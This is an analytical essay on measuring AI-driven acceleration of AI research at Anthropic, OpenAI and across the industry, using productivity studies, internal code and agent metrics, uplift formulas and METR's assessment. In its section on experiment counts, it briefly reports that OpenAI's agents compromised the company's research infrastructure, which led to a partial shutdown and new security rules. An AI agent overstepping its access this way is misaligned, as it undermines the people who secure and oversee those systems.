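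Early measurements overstate the lasting gain if people try hardest with a tool when it is new. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated a gain of 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance. They contrast this with an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, in which the gain had disappeared by the third month.

People can also get worse at working without AI. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If someone's unaided work has become slower, comparing it with their AI-assisted work will overstate how much faster they are than before AI existed.

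Short studies may also miss harm to people's understanding of their code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested coding agents with computer science students building websites, and found that the agents raised productivity but harmed the students' understanding of the code. Professionals may not be affected in the same way. But researchers who don't understand their own experimental code are more likely to misread its results, and the harm would come later, after a study of their speed had ended.

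## What do the AI companies' own records show?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures from their internal logs on how much code their staff merge, how long their AI agents run, and how many delegated tasks the agents finish. Unlike METR's trials, these figures cover the people who build leading models. But they measure activity, so using them to estimate how much faster research is going requires assumptions.

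### More code and more agents

The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day barely changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Kwa puts the amount at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. These figures are averages over everyone who contributes code, so the typical engineer's increase could be smaller.

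By then Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code. Anthropic considers that figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand. But it calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer spend four years on them, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

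OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for one agent, and the count includes agents that other agents start. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. The median person in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000.

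eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that the 3.1 measures running time, totaling 24.8 hours across several agents for each eight-hour human day. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours finding something useful. Some press coverage misread the figure, including Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), which described it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day.

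In November, OpenAI reported that agents now ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day and that the median researcher's daily use had risen to $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day. Use of $2,400 a day comes to $552,000 over a year of 230 working days. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but at this scale output per hour has probably risen more than output per dollar.

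Epoch AI looked for the same change in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request, then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's total was at least 24 hours on 8% of the days they contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. But on about three-quarters of the days, the total was less than 12 hours, or one and a half ordinary working days.

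Epoch AI treats these estimates as only an upper limit on the time saved. They are also rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest for a typical pull request. Contributors may have done other work that isn't in the public code, which would make their daily workload look smaller than it was. Even so, it would be surprising if most of them were getting eight times as much done.

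Google's nearest equivalent is the share of its new code that AI writes, which is 75%. That figure covers the whole company, so it is weak evidence about research at Google DeepMind.

### How much can the agents do without help?

Both companies also track how often agents succeed, which is more relevant than how long they run. The table gives the earliest and latest figures for each measure.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
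|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | 2–4 hour tasks finished without help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | 4–8 hour tasks finished without help | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

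The hours in OpenAI's rows are estimates of how long each task would take a person. Anthropic's 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how well defined they are, not by length. Another copy of Claude judges each session, counting it as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. In one open-ended case, tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing after a routine upgrade. Claude found the debugging setting that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected the work to take two to three days.

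The mix of tasks that researchers give agents also changes. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may hand over more of those tasks and keep the rest, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledged this problem with its November figures. The figures could also understate the improvement if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks of the same length.

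Agents still need a lot of supervision. In the six months before OpenAI's September publication, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition is compatible with frequent intervention, because it allows for human direction and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. An assistant that needed help this often would save a supervisor some time, but much less than the length of the tasks suggests.

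Success also varies with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's work AI does, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work logs, chat messages and documents and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated how far AI had taken it over.

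Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Weighted by human working time, it led 26% of the work, up from under 1% six months earlier, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none fully autonomously. Part of such a rise can come from small changes near the threshold for leading. If Claude went from doing slightly less than half of a task to slightly more, the index would count the whole task as newly led by AI, even if the person saved only a little more time.

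### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Claude does best when someone else sets a precise goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one speedup.

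Anthropic also gave agents a whole research problem, which was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It scored the results on a scale where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

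Choosing the next step in research is a harder test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A Claude model that had seen how the session ended then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those from Mythos Preview in 64%.

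The researcher had chosen badly in all of these moments, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Someone who always took the model's advice would avoid some bad choices but abandon many good plans. The improvement over time is more convincing, because each model faced the same 129 moments.

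### From code to researcher uplift

None of these numbers is a researcher uplift. Kwa tried to estimate it from the eightfold rise in merged code. Suppose that researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with code, and that each new line is as useful as an old one. The simplest model of a researcher's output is

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If β is 0.5 and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

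The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, a researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and at high values, either can easily replace the other. The formula corresponds to σ = 1, but nobody knows the true value for AI research.

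Kwa therefore used a more general version, in which U is the researcher uplift and g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Anthropic hasn't published g. But if researchers divide their time in the most productive way, g determines how much code they will write. Calling the increase in code M,

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Since M is 8, each value of σ allows only one value of g, and that gives U. Kwa's results, with half of working time originally spent on code, are:

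| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects offset each other. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more planning and analysis, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding far faster, which frees many hours for other work. When σ is high, extra code is more valuable and researchers spend most of their week producing it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

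Near σ = 1, the proportional change in U for each unit of σ is roughly

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M]

This is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e², which is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is very close to that by coincidence. If staff were merging fifty times as much code, the choice of σ would matter a great deal.

The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what colleagues and others considered reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.87x if the true share was 30%, and 4.3x if it was 70%.

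Under Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute, a 2.83x uplift with no extra chips would make research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). If better methods account for two-thirds of AI progress, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress.

### How well does the calculation hold up?

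AI probably speeds up some code more than other code. In a refined version of the model, Kwa separated low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, from high-stakes code that could ruin a large experiment. If researchers originally spent half their coding time on each, and AI makes low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast to write but high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast, the uplift falls to 2.49x. Other plausible splits gave 2.33x to 2.66x. The estimate stays above 2x because researchers would still produce more of both kinds.

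**Wordier code**, which takes more lines to do the same thing, is a bigger problem. Kwa analysed the ten developers in METR's first trial who had done jobs both with and without access to AI, and found that they wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The confidence interval ran from 1.22 to 2.57, and the models were much older than Anthropic's. Taking 1.83 at face value, eight times as many lines do only about 4.4 times as much (8 ÷ 1.83). The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.09x, and the version with two kinds of code gives 1.84x to 2.08x.

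Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and Kwa doesn't think later models are much wordier. Most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times should therefore be real. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since people who merge three times as much code have less time to read it and cut unnecessary parts.

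**Low-value code**, such as the unneeded dashboard, could lower the estimate further. Such code must have some value, or people wouldn't spend even a few minutes on it. But if AI makes it 25 times as fast to produce, it can be worth as little as a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code and still seem worth the time.

Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on Kwa's draft, thought these problems could defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, then eight times as many lines amounts to about 2.7 times as much useful code, and the uplift is only 1.63x. Rush agreed that an uplift of 2x was plausible, but thought Kwa had relied too heavily on a single measure.

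**Misallocated time** breaks an assumption of the general model. Kwa treats the amount of code people write as evidence of its value, because sensible researchers wouldn't spend time on code that didn't help. But many people enjoy coding with AI, and managers can easily see merged code. Suppose researchers should still spend half their week coding but now spend 65% of it that way. Other work falls by 30%, and the uplift drops from 2.83x to 2.37x (the square root of 8 × 0.7).

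The same data can support the opposite conclusion about value. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half the week before AI, researchers could use at most twice as much code as before. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much. Kwa concludes that the proportions can't be fixed, but someone confident that they are would conclude that three-quarters of the code was surplus. We can't tell from the code count alone which conclusion is right. A record of how staff now divide their time would help, especially if it included what they do with the hours they save.

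The table applies each change separately to the simple formula, then converts the result with Greenblatt's weights.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much equally useful code | 2.83x | 1.77x |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.09x | 1.50x |
| AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half has almost no value | 1.63x | 1.31x |
| Researchers spend 65% of their time coding when 50% would be best | 2.37x | 1.61x |
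| Coding took 30% of the week before AI | 1.87x | 1.41x |
| AI also makes all other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.22x | 1.90x |

The last row suggests that the estimate could also be too low. Claude now helps interpret results and plan next steps, and Kwa's main calculation doesn't count that help. But the estimate could be too high because Anthropic's contributors include people who build its products, and their extra code may not help research.

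Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. For coding help alone, 1.6x to 2.8x looks defensible, which would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. This is lower than the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, which Anthropic now expects was somewhat too high, and mostly higher than Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55x.

A survey at OpenAI suggests a similar range. The 101 respondents said what share of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, each person with agents is worth about 1.67 without them. The equivalent gain in working speed would be somewhat smaller, because a team of 100 loses more time to coordination than a team of 60. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they reflect the value of the whole team's work, which lines of code don't measure.

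### Why more activity need not mean faster progress

In records that begin in January 2025, the number of experiments per person at OpenAI was highest in August 2026. OpenAI found that the number rose along with use of Codex, but noted that its compute had also grown a great deal. The power capacity of its data centres roughly tripled in 2025 alone. More chips allow more experiments even if nobody works any faster, so the rise can't show how much Codex contributed.

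In August, OpenAI was also restricting work on its most advanced models. It had shut down part of its training system on 20 July after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and on 7 August it imposed further security rules on its Astra models. Over the next week, the computing capacity that these reinforcement learning projects devoted to Astra models fell by 59%. Capacity for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. OpenAI's researchers set a record for experiments per person while much of the company's work had shifted away from the models it most wanted to improve. The count of experiments doesn't distinguish tests on those models from tests on older ones.

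Counts also tend to cover the steps that have become fast, while the slow steps limit overall progress. Anthropic's staff now produce code faster than people can review it, and they come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic has also given part of the reviewing to Claude. It tested this automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot's website. If human reviewers are the constraint, doubling the amount of code again would only increase the amount waiting for review.

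Some of OpenAI's records that look less impressive may be better evidence that agents save useful time. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for getting technical help from other teams. Attendance has fallen at several teams' weekly or occasional sessions for help with failed experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Nobody gets credit for asking fewer questions, so people have little reason to inflate the trend. Fewer requests for help also save time for both the researchers and their helpers, though OpenAI hasn't estimated how much.

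Agents still play little part in deciding what to study. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in August, although use of the agents had grown in every category of research since January. In interviews for the November publication, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They also complained about the agents' research judgement. The Rundown AI quotes one researcher as having "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

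Ideas that improve a model are a much more direct measure of progress than lines of code or hours of running time, but a few interviews can't show how often agents have such ideas. A direct test would compare the models' rate of improvement with the amount of compute the company is using. Outsiders need internal data to do this, and Anthropic provided it for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

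## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI or extra compute the cause?

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous year and a half. METR reached this conclusion after eleven weeks with the company's internal data, and public benchmark scores also suggest an acceleration. METR thinks help from AI caused most of it, but this is much harder to establish because Anthropic may have given its researchers extra chips at the same time, and it was catching up with OpenAI for part of the period.

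### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Anthropic also showed them measurements from different stages of training and its forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team didn't try the unreleased models or ask to.

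Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic might therefore have wanted investors to hear that its research was speeding up. But Anthropic's chief executive was also calling for the whole industry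 to slow down, and METR kept control of its own methods and conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw what they hoped to see.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It explained that these details could help other developers speed up. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

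METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Full publication might not have settled the matter. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

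### How the acceleration is measured

The part that outsiders can examine best is the trend in the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared two slopes:

acceleration = AECI points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ AECI points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The main estimate was that Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast in the latest year as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, that year's progress would have taken nearly two years. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access to it, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models.

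An index of this kind has to combine tests of very different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built for comparison with the ECI. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results at once. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

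The formula also shows why very capable models are hard to score. On a question with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with an ability of 2 answers correctly 88% of the time, compared with 98% for an ability of 4 and 99.8% for an ability of 6. The last two models are as far apart in ability as the first two, but their results differ by less than two percentage points, so a few faulty questions could hide the gap or double it. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to 100%.

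The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which matter at least as much. For example, a rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark is a small gain in ability if the remaining tasks are only a little harder than the rest, but a large one if they are extremely hard. METR got estimates ranging from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 by changing the assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

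In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he has heard that Anthropic set the scale of its index using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI did, which made its scores too high. This doesn't affect the result, because a mistake like that shifts or stretches the whole scale evenly and leaves the ratio of the two slopes the same.

### Anthropic and the rest of the industry

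When METR included models from every developer, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Public scores suggest that timing also matters. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for released models, plus the score of 174 it reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Rates are in ECI points per year, calculated from the best score at the start and end of each period. The ratio to the earlier rate is in brackets.

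| Best model from | February 2024 – September 2025 | September 2025 – June 2026 | September 2025 – November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 (1.7x) | 24.3 (1.9x) |
| Any company | 14.8 | 18.0 (1.2x) | 21.6 (1.5x) |

The ratios up to November are very close to METR's 1.9 and 1.4, although METR used a different index and included unreleased models. Anthropic had the best model in February 2024, June 2026 and November 2026, so both rows start and end with the same models. They differ only in September 2025, when Anthropic's best model was 3.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had gained only about 5 points in the previous seven months, and its later rise looks steeper than the industry's because it is measured from that lower score.

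These rates depend heavily on individual models. If the middle period ended with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released twelve days before Fable 5, Anthropic's ratio would be 1.3 instead of 1.7.

Epoch AI's own trend for the whole industry, published before Fable 5.2 came out, is a straight line. The record score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The trend does not suggest a further acceleration in late 2025. But the record rose by 11.5 points between June and November 2026, compared with about 6 points at the trend's rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2, so Anthropic is probably not the only company speeding up. This evidence is only weeks old and comes from very few models.

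The industry had already accelerated once, in 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the record score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024. Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested the idea more carefully by fitting eight types of curve to early data, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that shoots up to infinity, and checking how well each predicted later results. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

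Three of the four measures in that study showed an acceleration, and all three mainly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. METR's finding is similarly limited to tasks with gradable results.

AI assistance can't have caused much of the 2024 acceleration, because Anthropic's staff estimated that summer that it made them only 20% more productive. A new way of training models was apparently enough to double the pace of progress then, so the recent doubling could also have an ordinary technical cause.

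The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist has suggested that Anthropic's recent acceleration is largely a delayed version of one OpenAI had already gone through, because Anthropic got the gains from large-scale reasoning training later. The dates fit reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came out five months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and Anthropic then fell further behind before it recovered.

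Delayed gains are a good explanation for the difference between Anthropic's ratio and the industry's, but not for why Anthropic's best score rose faster after June 2026, when it no longer had a competitor to catch up with. METR itself thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so nostalgebraist could be right about what started the acceleration even if AI is now sustaining it.

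### Was it a single jump?

In spring 2026, it was also reasonable to think that one large model explained the apparent acceleration. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months. Todd considered four explanations: a fluke or catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, AI learning general skills that make further progress on long tasks easier, and AI making Anthropic's researchers much faster. He favoured the first two. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A company can't increase the size of its models that much every few months.

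Todd also thought AI assistance was too weak to be the cause. If it made researchers 1.6 times as productive, as Greenblatt estimated, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Making six months of progress in two months would require progress to be three times as fast.

Anthropic's chart showed Mythos Preview ahead of the company's own trend, while outside estimates placed it roughly on the industry's trend. As one of Todd's readers pointed out, those estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores. The two results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind the rest of the industry.

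A single jump in progress looks like a lasting acceleration until later models are released. Suppose a company normally gains 13 points a year, and one huge model adds an extra 7. The company gains 20 points in the first year, an apparent acceleration of 1.5x. If it then returns to its normal pace, it gains 33 points over two years instead of the usual 26, and the apparent acceleration falls to about 1.3x. If its pace has lastingly increased, the ratio will stay high as it releases more models.

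At Anthropic the ratio rose instead of falling. The company had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in its documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Globaia, an environmental organisation that summarised the assessment. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could have supported a case for a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule it out. A one-off jump is now much less likely than it was in April, though a handful of models on an uncertain scale don't quite rule it out.

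### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's tentative answer is about 80%. This is a subjective estimate, unlike the 1.9, which was calculated. METR says the estimate has substantial uncertainty, and some of the evidence behind it isn't public.

METR is much more confident that training compute is not the cause. Anthropic was already training each generation of models with far more compute than the last before October 2025. This certainly makes the models better, but steady growth in training compute contributes to the rate of progress both before and after that date, so only faster growth could explain an acceleration. METR had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth doesn't explain the change.

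If AI progress doubled in speed while training compute stayed on its old trend, better methods must have arrived more than twice as fast. Greenblatt guesses that larger training runs used to provide a third of progress and better methods two-thirds. With that split, the contribution of better methods has to grow by a factor of 2.5 for total progress to double, because 1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2.

The interviews suggest how AI could have contributed to this. Brinsa reports that one researcher recalled that coding a single idea could take one or two days, so some experiments never got done. With AI's help, staff now test far more ideas. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So the help METR describes mostly lets people work faster, and they still choose the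 direction.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. If AI really made researchers 12 times as productive, overall progress would be nearly three times as fast even without extra compute, according to Greenblatt's formula.

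The factors that speed up progress multiply, so a natural way to divide the credit among them is by logarithms. If AI is responsible for 80% of a 2x acceleration, it contributes 2^0.8, or about 1.74x, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15x.

### Research compute as a rival explanation

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but thinks METR gave AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute, which also includes the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers test ten ideas in the time one used to take, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more chips.

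Tadepalli's argument uses Greenblatt's formula, with its weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI multiplies labour by u, and Anthropic responds by multiplying research compute by u as well. Then

research speed-up = u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u

Taking logarithms gives ln(speed-up) = 0.55 ln u + 0.45 ln u, so labour accounts for 55% of the log speed-up and compute for 45%, whatever the value of u.

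Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that 44% of the acceleration then comes from AI, 36% from extra research compute, and 20% from unidentified causes.

Several researchers METR interviewed made remarks that fit this account. One said that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli explains by saying that Anthropic can simply provide more.

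The argument assumes that extra compute costs the same per unit however much Anthropic adds, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. More chips for experiments means buying them in a tight market or taking them away from customers and training runs. If each further unit costs more than the last, Anthropic will add less. Let the cost of an additional unit rise in proportion to C^η, where C is research compute. Anthropic should stop adding compute when the benefit of one more unit no longer exceeds its cost, and under Greenblatt's formula that happens at

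ln C = [0.55 ÷ (0.55 + η)] × ln u

With η = 0, this gives C = u, the proportional increase Tadepalli assumes. If the cost of an additional unit of compute is multiplied by 2.5 each time compute doubles, η is about 1.3 and ln C is about 0.3 ln u. AI then gets about 80% of the credit shared between AI and compute. Tadepalli reaches the same figure, and adds that if labour and compute complement each other more strongly than the formula implies, AI's share stays below 75% even when that cost quadruples with each doubling.

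Anthropic may have been slow to move its chips, but AI would get 80% of the shared credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds such a slow response hard to believe, because deciding who gets compute is one of the main things the leading laboratories do.

METR's number would also hold if labour had a much higher weight. But Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, and if they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's weight should be below 0.55. With a proportional increase in compute, AI accounts for 56% of the acceleration at one end of the range of weights that Greenblatt finds plausible and 24% at the other.

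Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is the weak point in the argument because nobody outside the company has seen that compute. For the argument to hold, Anthropic's research compute must have risen above its previous trend, since growth at the old pace would only make up for ideas getting harder to find.

If AI and the extra compute it attracted made overall progress 1.74 times as fast, and better methods account for two-thirds of progress, research must have become about 2.1 times as fast. The table shows three combinations that would produce this speedup under Greenblatt's formula.

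| Research compute relative to its old trend | Researcher uplift needed | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| No extra | 3.9x | 80% |
| 1.6x | 2.6x | 57% |
| 2.1x | 2.1x | 44% |

An uplift of 3.9x is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's code output, which suggests a gain of 1.6x to 2.8x from coding help. Those figures are for the second quarter of 2026, and later models may have increased the gain, but the first row can be right only if AI also helps a lot with work other than coding.

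The last row is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's spending. Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier, barely above the usual fourfold annual growth that Josh You of Epoch AI calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Research compute could have risen to twice its old trend only if Anthropic also gave research a much larger share of its compute, or if most of the increase came in the third quarter, when spending jumped.

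The middle row avoids both problems. It is only one of many possible combinations, and it relies on METR's 80%, Greenblatt's weights and a guess about where progress comes from. Still, a figure between 44% and 80% looks more likely than either end.

Part of this dispute is about what "due to AI" means. Suppose that Anthropic bought extra chips for experiments only because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run. Without AI, Anthropic would have had neither the extra chips nor the faster work, so AI caused the whole speedup. But most of the speedup would also have been lost if Anthropic had used AI without buying the extra chips. Tadepalli suspects that METR counted the effects of extra research compute as effects of AI for this reason, and Barlark finds that plausible. If so, METR's number would better show what happens if AI assistance disappears, while Tadepalli's would be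 more useful for judging what a limit on research compute could achieve.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

These estimates matter to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and the company has to judge whether its models have reached it.

In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. A company that watches only for full automation could miss a doubling achieved by people using AI assistants, and METR later found roughly such a doubling.

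In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a speedup above twofold "plausible", as Brinsa reports.

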